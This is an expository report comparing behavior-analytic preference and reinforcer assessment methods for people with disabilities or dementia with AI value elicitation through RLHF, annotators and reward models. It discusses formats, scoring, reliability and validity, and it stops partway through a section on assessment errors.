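# What behavioral preference assessment can teach AI value elicitation

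## Preference, reinforcement and feedback: the background

Preference assessment is a set of procedures for working out what people like from what they do. A teacher or therapist offers a person some items, records which ones the person approaches, chooses or uses, and uses that record to rank the items. The procedures come from applied behavior analysis, a branch of psychology that studies how consequences change behavior and applies the findings in teaching and treatment. AI value elicitation has a similar aim. Developers show people an AI model's outputs, collect ratings, comparisons or everyday signals such as a thumbs-up, and estimate from these what people want the model to do.

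Both groups have to use a small number of responses to infer something they cannot see. A child might reach for juice instead of a cracker, or an annotator (a person who judges AI outputs to produce training or evaluation data) might click on the left-hand answer instead of the right-hand one. Someone then has to decide what that choice is evidence of. The child, for example, may have a lasting liking for juice, may be thirsty, or may have reached for the cup because it was nearer.

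The people whose preferences behavior analysts first set out to assess had severe or profound intellectual disabilities and little or no speech, so the analysts could not simply ask them. *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification* (Fisher, Piazza and colleagues, 1996) describes six such young people, aged five to seventeen, in a hospital unit for severe destructive behavior. Alec, eleven, could say or sign roughly five words: drink, bathroom, go, yes and more. Sara, seventeen, had no communication that the staff could recognize. The staff wanted to reduce the harm the children did to themselves and others by rewarding other behavior, so they needed to know what would work as a reward for each child.

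The autistic rights movement rejects applied behavior analysis, arguing that it trains people to seem normal instead of accepting them as they are, and citing its history of punishments, including electric shocks. The criticism also applies to preference assessment, because practitioners usually assess what people like so they can use it to change behavior that someone else has targeted.

### Why caregivers' opinions fell short

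The traditional way to pick rewards was to ask parents and staff, who may have known the person for years. Green, Reid and colleagues (1988) compared caregivers' opinions with observation in *Identifying Reinforcers for Persons with Profound Handicaps*. They offered items one at a time to seven people with profound and multiple disabilities and recorded which items each person approached. The results did not match what caregivers had said. The researchers then used some of the items as rewards in skill training with five of the participants. Items that the participants had consistently approached typically worked. Items that caregivers had recommended worked only if the participants had also approached them, so the recommendations added nothing to the observations. The training test included only five people, but the same group reported the same pattern in a 1991 study.

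Fisher and colleagues measured the mismatch. Each child's main caregiver (five mothers and a grandmother) ranked sixteen standard items, from a mirror to an ice pack, by how much they expected the child to like them. The child then chose between the items in every possible pair, 120 pairs in about an hour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the caregivers' and children's rankings agreed perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship between them. The correlation was .19, low enough for chance to explain. Caregivers also ranked items they had named themselves, some as specific as smooth peanut butter on lightly toasted bread, and there the correlation was .32. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that figure, but it is still low. Its square is about .10, so the caregivers' rankings accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in the children's.

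Other results show caregivers predicting preferences more accurately. Newton, Ard and Horner (1993), in *Validating Predicted Activity Preferences of Individuals with Severe Disabilities*, asked 24 staff members to sort 144 activities into "likes a lot", "likes" and "dislikes" on behalf of 14 people, and then had those people choose between pairs of the activities. The staff ratings predicted 78% of the choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Predictions were more accurate when the ratings of the two activities were further apart.

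That last detail partly reconciles the numbers. A staff member who knows that someone loves swimming and hates bingo will get that pair right, but may not know whether the person prefers swimming to a car ride. The caregivers in Fisher's study listed only things they thought the child liked, so most of the comparisons were close. Close comparisons can't be the full explanation, because the caregivers did even worse on the standard list, which nobody had selected for the child. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the caregivers were unfamiliar with how the child responded to those items, since few parents will have watched their child with a hibiscus flower or a vibrating pillow.

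Written care plans have a mixed record as well. In 1999, Reid and colleagues checked the preferences listed in the plans of people with profound multiple disabilities. According to their abstract, which the website Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, 33% of the sampled items were strong preferences and 42% were moderate ones. For two participants, the plans also listed several things the person did not prefer, some of which the person often avoided.

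Carers may do better with people who can speak for themselves. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, a 2026 study of four participants, carers named six of the seven items that the participants named. But observation also picked up a preference that one participant, Dorothy, and her carers missed. Dorothy said she liked drawing, and her carers said drawing and arts and crafts. When the researchers offered her a range of activities, a puzzle was among her top three, though neither she nor her carers had mentioned puzzles.

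Caregivers were still good at suggesting which items to rank, even though they ranked them poorly. In the second half of their study, Fisher and colleagues gave five of the children a choice between two chairs, or two squares taped on the floor. One came with the child's favorite from the standard list and the other with the child's favorite from the caregiver's list. The children mostly chose the item from the caregiver's list, though some of them wavered. Caregivers' suggestions matter a good deal because an assessment can only rank the items someone thought to include.

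AI development also uses stand-ins. Annotators often judge on behalf of users they will never meet, and an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person, is even further removed from those users. Studies of caregivers suggest looking for problems in close comparisons and with unfamiliar material, though we can't use those studies to determine how well these stand-ins perform.

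### Choice, preference, reinforcer and value

This report has so far used "like", "prefer" and "choose" in similar ways, but they need to be distinguished. A choice is a single observable act of taking one thing when others were available. A preference is a ranking of things by how much a person likes them, and choices are evidence of it. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent, whatever anyone says or feels about it. A value is something a person thinks is worth having or doing and would stand by after thinking it over.

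A man at a weekly staff meeting chooses a ginger biscuit because it is nearest. He prefers chocolate ones and would have taken one if both had been within reach. The organizer notices this and starts saving chocolate biscuits for people who arrive on time, but he keeps arriving late. She then starts letting punctual people leave ten minutes early, and he begins to arrive on time. The early finish is a reinforcer for his punctuality and the chocolate biscuit is not, even though he prefers it to ginger. He is also trying to give up sugar, for reasons he takes seriously, and would be glad if the biscuits were gone. Someone who saw only which biscuit he took would learn his choice, but not his preference, what reinforces his punctuality, or his wish to give up sugar.

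Teachers find in practice that a preferred item may not work as a reinforcer. Chazin and Ledford's *Preference Assessments*, an online EBIP guide for people who teach young children with disabilities, describes a child who dislikes vegetables and has to choose among six of them. The child may well pick some over others, which gives the teacher a ranking, but is unlikely to do schoolwork for the top-ranked vegetable. A ranking shows the order of the items but not whether the top one is any good. Chazin and Ledford also point out that a reinforcer can stop working within hours. A child may choose a food before lunch and refuse to do anything for it afterwards.

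Not everyone distinguishes choice from preference in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) opens by noting that the notion of preference varies between disciplines and that nobody has yet produced a treatment that suits them all. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental side and speaking only of choice behavior. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the encyclopedia, and the view of preference as a psychological ranking now seems to prevail in both economics and psychology. Behavior analysts are closer to Samuelson in practice, since they record only approach, choice and use. For the comparison with AI, it seems better to distinguish the two, if only because people often choose for reasons that have little to do with liking.

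The word "value" causes a different confusion. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on training AI with human feedback, Lambert notes that the word has two senses in that literature and that papers do not always distinguish them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a value is an estimate of future reward. In discussions of AI alignment, it is a moral or ethical principle. A system can estimate future reward very accurately and still get moral principles wrong. Value elicitation is about what people consider worthwhile, so it needs a sense closer to the second, but broad enough to include a resolution to eat less sugar.

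### The two sequences

Behavior analysts first run a preference assessment, which is quick and covers many items. They then run a reinforcer assessment, a slower test of whether the person will do something to obtain one of the top-ranked items. Pace and colleagues combined the two in 1985. According to Fisher and colleagues, Pace's team offered sixteen items one at a time, picked those that a person approached on more than 80% of trials, and then found that these items tended to increase a behavior when they followed it. Researchers still use this sequence. In *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026) had two autistic people choose between pictures of different kinds of social interaction, and then ran three reinforcer assessments with increasingly complex tasks.

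The usual sequence in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert says developers adopted for tasks where a reward is hard to write by hand. It has three steps. First, developers collect judgments from annotators, such as which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better (Lambert's example of a case with no correct answer). Second, they use many such judgments to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any output. Third, they train the AI model to produce outputs that score highly.

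Nothing in the three steps corresponds to the reinforcer assessment. Developers can check whether the reward model predicts judgments they held back from its training, but those are more judgments of the same kind, as if a behavior analyst had checked one round of choices against another. Many developers also run trials with users or track how people use a product, but the three steps can be completed without either.

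Preference assessment and RLHF both involve reinforcement, but the shared vocabulary makes it easy to miss that they reinforce different things. "Reward" came into machine learning from the study of animal behavior and operant conditioning, as Lambert notes, but RLHF reinforces the model's behavior, not the annotator's. When Fisher's group gave a child an item for sitting in a chair and the child sat there more, they learned that the item was a reinforcer for that child. When a model produces more of what its reward model scores highly, developers learn that the training worked, but nothing new about the annotator.

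Unlike the child, who gets to drink the juice he or she reaches for, an annotator who picks a poem also usually gets only another pair of poems to compare. Lambert, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, separates the question "what do I want?" from the question "is X better than Y?", and annotators mostly answer the second. Their answers may be sincere and still be a weak guide to what they, or anyone else, would make an effort to get. A reinforcer assessment would help by testing what people will work for, although it wouldn't show whether they value it.

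### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result on another day or with another observer. Validity is the degree to which it measures what its users take it to measure. The most testable kind is criterion validity, which is how well a measure predicts an independent outcome it is supposed to predict. For a preference assessment, that outcome is the result of a reinforcer assessment.

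A measure can be reliable without being valid. In Fisher's study, two observers independently recorded whether a child approached an item, and on average they agreed 98% of the time. This shows that approach is easy to observe. The study used the chairs and squares to test whether approach also predicts anything. Or suppose that the child who dislikes vegetables ranks the same six in the same order every Monday for a year. The ranking would be highly repeatable, but it wouldn't help a teacher choose an effective reward. It would still be a valid guide to which vegetable the child will take next Monday, so a measure's validity depends on what it is used for.

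A measure with a lot of random error cannot predict much. Under classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, the correlation between a measure and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, so a reliability of .49 limits the correlation to .70. This rule assumes that what is being measured stays the same, but preferences can change. Fisher and colleagues assessed each child's preferences at one point in time and named this as a limitation, because a later change in a child's choices could come from a poor measure or from a real change in preference.

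Agreement measures reliability, and it is easy to compute in AI work because it needs only a second annotator or a repeated question. But if every annotator favored the more confident of two answers, they would agree almost perfectly, and the reward model would learn to score answers on their confidence.

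## How the behavioral assessments are run and scored

Behavior analysts use five main formats to assess preferences. The formats differ in how many items a person sees at once and in what happens to an item after the person takes it. These differences largely determine what the scores can mean. Here, a trial is a single offer, and a round is one full pass through the items.

### Before the first trial

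Staff who know a person well can choose which items to offer themselves, and others interview parents or carers. The Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Paired Stimulus (PS) Preference Assessment Session Description*, a protocol for experienced staff, calls for six to twelve items that staff believe the person likes at least somewhat.

The student then samples each item. A therapist shows how a toy works, puts it on the table, and lets the student have it for five to ten seconds if he or she approaches it. If the item is food, the student gets a small bite. If the student doesn't approach an item within five seconds, the therapist prompts him or her to try it, then gives another chance to approach it. Without sampling, a student might pass over a toy that lights up simply because he or she doesn't know what it does.

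Some options, such as social interactions, can't be set out on a table, but assessors can show them in pictures or videos. Newman and colleagues had two boys choose between kinds of social interaction using photographs of the experimenter doing each one. Before the first session of each day, they prompted the boys to pick every card once, and after each pick they did what the card showed. With pictures, the person also has to connect the image with the real thing. Both boys had already scored at least 90% on a test of identifying actions in photographs. Guérin, Rodriguez and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism*, propose letting children choose a therapy animal from videos, but only if they can match videos to objects with 80% accuracy.

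### Single-stimulus assessment

In Pace and colleagues' one-at-a-time format, the assessor offers each item a fixed number of times, in random order. An item's score is the percentage of those trials on which the person approached it, so an item approached on nine of ten trials scores 90%. At ten trials per item, six items would take 60 trials.

Analysts choose which response to measure based on what the person can do. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, the researchers showed a 91-year-old woman, Nina, seven items in turn and asked whether she liked each one. If she touched it, pointed at it, picked it up or asked for it, they let her have it for 30 seconds and timed how long she used it. *Pre-Session Assessment of Preferences for Students with Profound Multiple Disabilities* (2000) instead measured smiling and laughing in four students.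 The researchers presented four items and treated the one that produced the most seconds of smiling or laughing as preferred.

Some people approach nearly everything when items are offered one at a time. If a child reaches for all sixteen items on every trial, each item scores 100%, and the analyst learns that the child will accept them all but not which to use.

### Paired-choice assessment

Fisher and several colleagues from the caregiver study had already addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers* (1992). They offered two items together and gave the person only the one they approached first. This showed clearer differences in preference than offering items one at a time, and better predicted which items would work as rewards.

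The Kennedy Krieger protocol follows the 1992 method. Staff write each possible pair of items on an index card, shuffle the cards and draw one. The therapist holds the two items about two feet from the student and two feet apart. If the student approaches one within five seconds, the therapist hands it over for about 30 seconds, or until the student has eaten it, and puts the other out of sight.

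Reaching at least six inches toward an item counts as an approach, as does leaning toward it, asking for it, smiling while looking at it, or looking at it for three seconds. Counting a three-second look seems generous, since people also stare at things they find strange. The protocol partly makes up for this by also requiring the student to use the item. Food counts only if the student eats it without spitting any out. If the student takes a toy and then throws it, staff record both an approach and an avoidance, and the trial adds nothing to the toy's score.

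An item's score is the percentage of its trials on which the student both approached and used it. Pairing each of *n* items with every other item gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six items make 15 pairs, twelve make 66 and sixteen make 120. Many researchers show each pair twice, swapping left and right, so that a habit of reaching to one side does not favor any item. Six items then take 30 trials.

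*Evaluating two iterations of a paired stimulus preference assessment* (MacNaul, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared showing each pair once with showing it twice, using both versions with seven people. Showing each pair once took 6.6 minutes on average, and showing it twice took 12.9. The results corresponded closely, and the researchers found no significant difference in problem behavior, side bias or the time people took to choose. Seven people are too few to rule out a modest difference, but showing each pair once seems like a good way to save time with someone who has no side bias.

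The institute treats items that score above 80% as highly preferred, a threshold that is harder to reach on a short list. If staff show each pair of six items once, every item has five trials and must win all five to score above 80%, which only one item can do. With twelve items, one that loses two of its eleven trials still scores 82%. *Evaluation of Mixed Multiple- and Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessments with Adults* (Thiessen, 2009) defines highly preferred items as those that score at least 80%, which on the six-item list would include an item that lost once. So the number of "highly preferred" items in someone's file depends partly on how many items the staff tested and whether the threshold was "above" or "at least" 80%.

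### Multiple-stimulus assessment, with and without replacement

In MSW, Windsor, Piché and Locke's 1994 format, the analyst puts all the items out at once. The person picks one and uses it, and the analyst puts it back for the next trial. An item's score is the percentage of all trials on which the person chose it.

Windsor's team compared MSW and paired-choice assessments of six items with eight adults with severe to profound developmental disabilities. According to Thiessen, MSW took 50 trials in total and paired-choice took 150. Both formats gave the same top item for six of the eight people. Kendall's tau between the full rankings averaged .75. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of items in the same order and −1 when they reverse every pair. For six items without ties, .75 means agreement on about 13 of the 15 pairs.

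MSW works less well for people with a strong favorite. Someone who takes the juice on every trial reveals nothing about how they rank the other five items. DeLeon and Iwata (1996), in *Evaluation of a multiple-stimulus presentation format for assessing reinforcer preferences*, dealt with this by leaving the chosen item out of later trials. They compared the new format, MSWO, with MSW and paired-choice in seven people. Some items that people chose in the other two formats but never in MSW later worked as reinforcers.

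In the Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Multiple Stimulus Without Replacement (MSWO) Preference Assessment Session Description*, the therapist lines up six to ten items about two inches apart and says "pick one". The student gets the chosen item for about 30 seconds while the therapist blocks access to the others. If the student touches two items, the first counts as the choice. The therapist then takes the chosen item away, moves the leftmost remaining item to the right end, spaces the row evenly again, and asks for another choice. The round ends when no items are left or 30 seconds pass without a choice.

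One round of six items takes at most six trials. The institute asks for at least three rounds, continuing until the order settles or five rounds are complete.

In 2002, Graff and Ciccone examined how much of this work analysts could skip. According to Thiessen, they ran seven rounds with 15 people and repeated the assessment with 12 of them six months later, which gave 27 sets of results. They then checked how often shorter versions would have found the same top item. Five rounds would have found it in 22 of the 27 sets, three rounds in 19, and seven rounds stopped after three choices each in 25. Seven rounds of three choices and three rounds of seven choices both take 21 trials, so if only the favorite matters, it seems better to shorten the rounds than to drop some of them. These figures probably overstate how well all the shortcuts work, since each one reuses part of the data it is supposed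 to match.

### Free-operant assessment

Roane and colleagues' 1998 format has no trials. Craig (2018), in *The Effects of the Duration of Free Operant Preference Assessments*, used it with three autistic children in their homes. Craig arranged six items in a semicircle, took the child to each one, named it and prompted the child to use it. The child was then told he could go and play, and for two or five minutes nobody took anything away or interrupted him.

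Craig divided the session into ten-second intervals and scored each item by the percentage of intervals in which the child touched it for at least a second. The method is easy to use by hand but coarse, because a one-second touch counts as much as ten seconds of play. Other researchers time the contact directly.

Free access also limits what an analyst can offer. One family did not want their child to have unrestricted food and drink during sessions, so Craig replaced those items with toys. As in MSW, if a child spends the whole session with the train, the other items go unranked.

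### One set of preferences, several sets of scores

Suppose a girl likes all six items on a list, always prefers them in the same order, and never tires of any of them. The table shows the scores the items would get in the four formats that use trials, if the analyst presents every pair and continues each MSWO round until she has taken the last item.

| Place in her order | Single-stimulus | Paired-choice | MSW | MSWO |
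|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 100% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Third | 100% | 60% | 0% | 33% |
| Fourth | 100% | 40% | 0% | 25% |
| Fifth | 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Sixth | 100% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The MSWO scores come from dividing the number of times she chose an item by the number of trials on which it was available. Over five rounds, she takes her favorite on the first trial each time, so it scores 5/5, or 100%. Her second choice is on the table for two trials in every round and scores 5/10, or 50%. Her last choice is there for all six and scores 5/30, or 17%. (The Kennedy Krieger protocol states this fraction upside down. Anyone following it literally would give her second choice 200%.)

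In MSWO, her first two items are 50 points apart and her last two are about three points apart. These gaps follow from the procedure and don't measure how strongly she likes anything. Her scores would be the same whether she barely preferred bubbles to a pin toy and liked both far more than a book, or adored the bubbles and liked the rest about equally. Paired-choice spaces the items evenly, also because of its procedure, and gives her last choice 0% even though she likes it.

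Her MSWO scores would change if she were less consistent. If she took the bubbles first and the pin toy second in three rounds, and reversed them in the other two, the bubbles would score 5/7, or 71%, and the pin toy 5/8, or 63%. The gap would be narrower because her order varied, which could mean that she likes the two about equally or that she wasn't paying attention. The scores also depend on the scoring method. The Kennedy Krieger protocol averages the percentages from separate rounds, which would give 80% and 70% for the same picks.

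Thiessen ended each round when one item remained, since there was nothing left to choose between, so an item that always came last would score 0%. If Thiessen had offered that item alone and the person had taken it, it would have scored above zero without moving up the ranking. The dementia researchers reported their MSWO results as the average place at which a person took each item, rather than as percentages. This is easier to read, but it gives no more information about how strongly the person preferred each item.

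### Declining to choose

Students sometimes choose nothing, and the formats handle this differently. In the Kennedy Krieger version of paired-choice, a student who approaches neither item tries each one separately and then sees the pair again. If the student still doesn't choose, the therapist moves to the next pair. In MSWO, the round ends after 30 seconds without a choice, and staff record the remaining items as "not selected". They use the same label whether the student dislikes everything left, has had enough of the assessment, or isn't paying attention.

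Refusal is easier to interpret when there is a visible option to have nothing. Newman's group included a blank white card that brought no interaction when picked. Neither boy ever picked it, so they preferred every interaction on offer to being left alone for a few seconds. The card gives the ranking a zero point by showing whether an option is better than nothing, which comparisons among six toys cannot show. The result is unsurprising because the researchers recruited boys whose caregivers said they liked several kinds of interaction.

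In *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions*, Taylor, Tevis and Morris (2026) also offered solitude as an option to children who had been indifferent to, or avoided, an adult's company. If a child chose it, the adult turned away for ten seconds. If a child touched neither image on the screen after two five-second chances, the researchers recorded "no selection", so they could distinguish a child who chose solitude from one who did not respond.

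Neither arrangement lets a person leave. Under both Kennedy Krieger protocols, staff ignore all problem behavior, though they set rules beforehand for stopping if someone might get hurt. The dementia researchers, however, told participants at the start of each session that they didn't have to use anything and could stop at any time. They had also asked carers how each person showed distress, and would have ended a session if they had seen those signs, but they saw none.

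### Time and distress

DeLeon and Iwata found that MSWO took less than half as long as paired-choice. The savings in other assessments depend on the number of items and rounds. With six items, three rounds of MSWO take up to 18 trials, while showing each pair once takes 15. With seven items, both methods take up to 21 trials. With twelve, MSWO takes up to 36 and paired-choice takes 66. In Thiessen's study of five adults and eight foods, MSWO averaged 20 trials, while paired-choice took 56 because each pair was shown twice.

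A quick assessment saves no time if the result is unclear. *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* describes clinicians who gave a girl called Farah two rounds of MSWO with six toys. They could not identify an order of preference after those 12 trials, so they ran a 30-trial paired-choice assessment, which ranked bubbles first and a book last.

Every format except free-operant assessment involves taking items away from people, often every 30 seconds. This is hardest on those who have learned that hitting or screaming gets an item back. In *The effects of preference assessment type on problem behavior*, Tung, Donaldson and Kahng compared three formats in people with this history. Paired-choice and MSWO both produced more problem behavior than free-operant assessment. Craig explains that Tung's team matched access time across the formats by letting each person keep items in the other two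 for as long as the longest time he or she had spent with an item in a two-minute free-operant session. Longer turns alone therefore don't explain the difference. The rankings were similar across formats, and free-operant assessment was the quickest.

Free access may not be gentler for everyone. The dementia researchers cite a 2011 study by Kang and colleagues that found the same pattern in children whose problem behavior got them items. But children whose problem behavior got them attention had more trouble in free-operant sessions, where the adult mostly keeps quiet. One of the three children in Craig's study responded badly to free-operant assessment at either length.

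Repetition is itself a burden, particularly for people who can talk and wonder what is going on. In an earlier study of people with dementia, one participant asked, "Why are you asking me again? I thought I just did this."

### Fitting the format to the person

Teachers can narrow the choice of assessment by asking what a child can do. EBIP's *Multiple Stimulus without Replacement (MSWO) Preference Assessment* recommends paired-choice for a child who can pick a better item over a worse one but cannot look over more than two at a time. If the child can't make that choice, or takes only what is on one side, the guide recommends single-stimulus or free-operant assessment. The Kennedy Krieger Institute cautions against MSWO for students who grab the first thing they see.

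An array that is too large for someone can produce a ranking that looks normal but is wrong. Thiessen describes a 2009 study by Davies and colleagues in which nine adults chose among six foods. Four had a clear favorite in paired-choice but a different favorite in MSWO. These four generally chose their paired-choice favorite more often as the array got smaller, which suggests that they had trouble taking in the full array. Thiessen tried to solve this with a hybrid, tested with five adults, that presented four foods at a time and then used pairs to merge the two short rankings. The hybrid took 29 trials on average and matched paired-choice no better than ordinary MSWO did, perhaps because these adults could already manage more than four items.

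The dementia researchers chose a format for each of four participants. Luka and Dorothy could scan a row, could keep going for more than ten minutes and enjoyed comparing things, so the researchers used MSWO with them. Nina could not move her head enough to scan a row and needed a walker, so they brought her one item at a time. Anna walked without help but talked so much that they doubted she would choose from a row, so they gave her ten minutes of free access. These matches are sensible, but the researchers tried only one format with each person, so the study can't show that they were the best.

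The researchers also varied how they presented each format, and this affected where Dorothy ranked drawing. She kept asking whether the items were for sale, and she offered the researchers tea. She chose a drawing pad but had not used it when they returned. They suspected that she was being polite, so in some later sessions they told her that the items were already paid for and that she would not offend anyone by disliking them. In the standard sessions she had chosen drawing third, fourth or fifth. After the new introduction she chose it only once, in last place. The rest of her ranking stayed much the same.

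Anna's results changed far more. In the standard sessions she talked to the researcher, touched the cards and a magazine for less than 5% of the time, and ignored the book. For the adapted sessions, the researchers first chatted with her for ten minutes and then said they had papers to fill in. She spent an average of 58% of these sessions with the book. Because the researchers changed two things at once, it is hard to tell whether she turned to the book because she had talked enough or because she saw that they were busy. Her time with the book also varied, from 4% of one session to 82% of another.

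## How well assessed preferences predict reinforcement

Anna could have the book just by picking it up. In most preference assessments, the person only has to reach for an item or touch it. A teacher who plans to use the book as a reward also needs to know whether Anna would do something harder to get it, and how much she would do. Behavior analysts find this out with a reinforcer assessment, which has three main forms, and an item can pass one and fail another.

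### Three forms of the test

In a single-response test, the person can do only one thing to earn a reward. Thiessen used this test with the five adults who had ranked eight foods. In the baseline phase, pressing a switch produced only a click. In the second phase, every press also brought a top-ranked food. Thiessen took the switch away while the person ate and did not count that time, since slow eaters would otherwise have seemed less willing to press. Thiessen then ran both phases again.

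In *Preference for Food and Non-food Items of Known Reinforcing Values*, Heckert (2018) explains why analysts repeat the phases. A single rise in pressing might come from practice or a good mood. If pressing rises when food follows it, falls when the food stops and rises again when the food returns, the food is very likely the cause. The test compares each person only with themselves, so it can give a clear answer about one individual. But it needs a response that the person wouldn't make anyway. Heckert had to leave bursts of switch pressing out of one participant's baseline, perhaps because that person liked pressing the switch.

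In a choice test, which analysts call a concurrent arrangement, two or more responses are available at once and each earns something different. In *Assessing Social Consequences for Task Completion in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, DeZayas, Pendergrass and colleagues (2026) put identical schoolwork on both sides of a table. An adult on one side praised the participant's work, and an adult on the other looked busy with a magazine or a crossword. Five of the six participants spent more time on the praise side. When the choice was between praise and conversation about a favorite topic, four of the six spent more time on the conversation side.

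In a progressive-ratio test, the number of responses required for a reward rises until the person stops. The highest requirement the person completes is called the break point. In *A comparison between traditional economical and demand curve analyses*, Reed, Luiselli and colleagues (2009) gave this test to Justin, a nineteen-year-old who communicated with picture icons. He pressed a switch to earn pieces of a snack, with one of six snacks available in each session. The first two pieces took one press each, the next two took two each, and the requirement then rose through 5, 10 and 20 to 30. A session ended when he went a minute without pressing. His break point was 2 for Cheerios, 5 for Goldfish crackers and 20 for Sour Patch Kids. Pringles, Doritos and Gushers all reached 30, the last step in the series, so their break points can't show which of the three he would have worked hardest for.

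Testing how well an item works as a reinforcer takes many sessions. *Correspondence of Single Versus Daily Preference Assessment Outcomes and Reinforcer Efficacy* (Hodnett, Trosclair-Lasserre and colleagues, 2011) describes such tests as too laborious for most treatment settings. Clinicians therefore often rely on the preference ranking alone, which makes its accuracy important.

### Whether the favorite works

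The items that Pace's team identified with single-stimulus assessment in 1985 tended to work as rewards. *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers* found that paired-choice scores predicted this better than single-stimulus scores. It compared the two formats using a choice test, which measured which items produced more responding when two were available.

Some of that advantage may come from the similarity between the assessment and the test, since both offer two items and record which one the person chooses. Single-stimulus scores came from trials in which the person never chose between items, but they were used to predict such a choice.

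Piazza, Fisher and colleagues (1996), in *Using a choice assessment to predict reinforcer effectiveness*, tested the middle and bottom of the ranking as well as the top. They gave four people with severe to profound disabilities choices between high-, middle- and low-ranked items. High-ranked items worked as reinforcers for all four people. Middle-ranked items worked for two, but only when the alternative was a low-ranked item. Low-ranked items did not work against high- or middle-ranked ones. The ranking therefore predicted which of two items would be the more effective reinforcer.

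Favorites have also mostly worked as reinforcers in single-response tests. Thiessen describes a 2000 study by Carr, Nicholson and Higbee, who used MSWO with three autistic children and then used the ranked items to reward behaviors from each child's curriculum. The first-ranked item produced the most responding in every child. An item from the middle of the ranking increased responding slightly in two children and not at all in the third, and the last-ranked item had little or no effect. Graff and Ciccone tested the top item with four of the people in their study, and it reinforced responding in all four.

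In Thiessen's study, their favorite foods increased pressing in all five adults. Some of these foods had been chosen on fewer than 80% of trials, below the usual cutoff for "highly preferred". When the assessment formats identified different favorites for the same person, those foods were about equally effective as reinforcers.

The least favorable result comes from Higbee, Carr and Harrison (2000), in *Further Evaluation of the Multiple-Stimulus Preference Assessment*. They gave brief assessments to nine people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities, then used each person's top-ranked item as a reward. The item worked for six of them but not for the other three.

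*Comparison of the predictive validity and consistency among preference assessment procedures* (Kang et al., 2013) reviewed 14 studies that compared assessment formats. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, items from paired-choice and MSW assessments did best in later reinforcer tests, while longer sessions and pictures in place of real items made predictions worse. MSW did well even though it can leave most of the items unranked. A format can be good at finding one effective reward and still be bad at finding the others.

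### Items that lose and still work

Piazza's team never tested the low-ranked items on their own, so their study can't show whether those items would have worked if nothing better had been available. Roscoe, Iwata and Kahng tested this in *Relative versus Absolute Reinforcement Effects* (1999). They gave eight people with intellectual disabilities both a single-stimulus and a paired-choice assessment, then picked a high-preference and a low-preference item for each person. The person had chosen the high-preference item on at least 75% of trials in both assessments. They had approached the low-preference item every time it appeared alone, but had chosen it on no more than 25% of paired trials.

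The researchers first ran a choice test in which one response earned the high-preference item and another earned the low-preference item. Seven of the eight people consistently favored the high-preference item, as the paired-choice scores predicted. The researchers then ran a single-response test in which only the low-preference item was available. Six of those seven people responded as fast for it as they had for the high-preference item in the choice test, but the low-preference item did not reinforce the seventh person's responding.

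Roscoe and colleagues distinguish between relative reinforcement, whether one reward works better than another, and absolute reinforcement, whether a reward works at all. A low paired-choice score is evidence about relative reinforcement, so a teacher who takes it to mean that a reward doesn't work will discard effective rewards.

Newman and colleagues found the same thing with social interaction. Marley, seventeen, had chosen head rubs on 92% of picture trials and eye contact on 22%. The researchers gave him three boards. Touching one earned him a few seconds of head rubs, touching another earned a few seconds of eye contact, and touching the third earned nothing. In two rounds he touched the head-rub board 13.1 and 18.5 times a minute and the eye-contact board not at all. When they removed the head-rub board, he touched the eye-contact board 5.9 and 7.4 times a minute and almost never touched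 the board that earned nothing. Eye contact was a reinforcer for him, although he worked for it at less than half the rate he had for head rubs.

Alex, fourteen, liked to have the experimenter repeat his phrases in the same tone of voice. With all three boards available, he worked for this at 7.7 and then 15.6 touches a minute, and almost never worked for comments about his schedule. When the schedule comments were the only interaction available, he worked for them at 16.8 and then 20 touches a minute, faster than he had ever worked for his favorite. Newman and colleagues suggest he may have divided his touches among the boards when his favorite was available. But the other boards got less than one touch a minute, so this can't account for much of the difference. Practice seems a better explanation, because his rate rose in each successive phase with rewards and the schedule comments came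 last. The researchers never tested his favorite against the no-interaction board alone, so we don't know how fast he would have worked for it by then.

Carr's results seem to conflict with Roscoe's, since the last-ranked items had little or no effect as reinforcers for the three autistic children. But the teams chose their items differently. Roscoe's team used low-preference items that people always accepted when nothing else was on offer, while Carr's team used whichever item ranked last of eight, which a child might not have wanted at all. Carr's team also rewarded schoolwork, which may take more effort than a simple response. In *Evaluation of Absolute and Relative Reinforcer Value Using Progressive-Ratio Schedules* (Francisco, Borrero and Sy, 2008), low-preference items offered alone worked as reinforcers for two of three people.

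So it seems reasonable to treat a low-ranked item as untested as a reinforcer, especially if the person readily takes it when nothing else is available. Exact rank may matter little even near the top. *A comparison of preference-assessment methods* (Verriden and Roscoe, 2016) found that favorites from an initial assessment worked just as well as favorites identified immediately before a reinforcer test.

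### How each format makes mistakes

A false positive is an item that ranks high but fails as a reward. A false negative is an item that ranks low, or never gets chosen, but would have worked as a reward. How often each happens depends on the assessment format and on what the analyst wants to know.

Single-stimulus assessment should produce few false negatives, because the person has nothing better to reach for. Its main risk is false positives, since reaching for something once takes little effort. The low-preference items in Roscoe's study had perfect single-stimulus scores, which correctly predicted reinforcement for six of the seven people and gave a false positive for the other.

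Paired-choice assessment has the opposite weakness. If a child likes six toys, one of them still has to come last, which can produce a false negative. The method can also produce a false positive when every item on the list is poor, as with the six vegetables.

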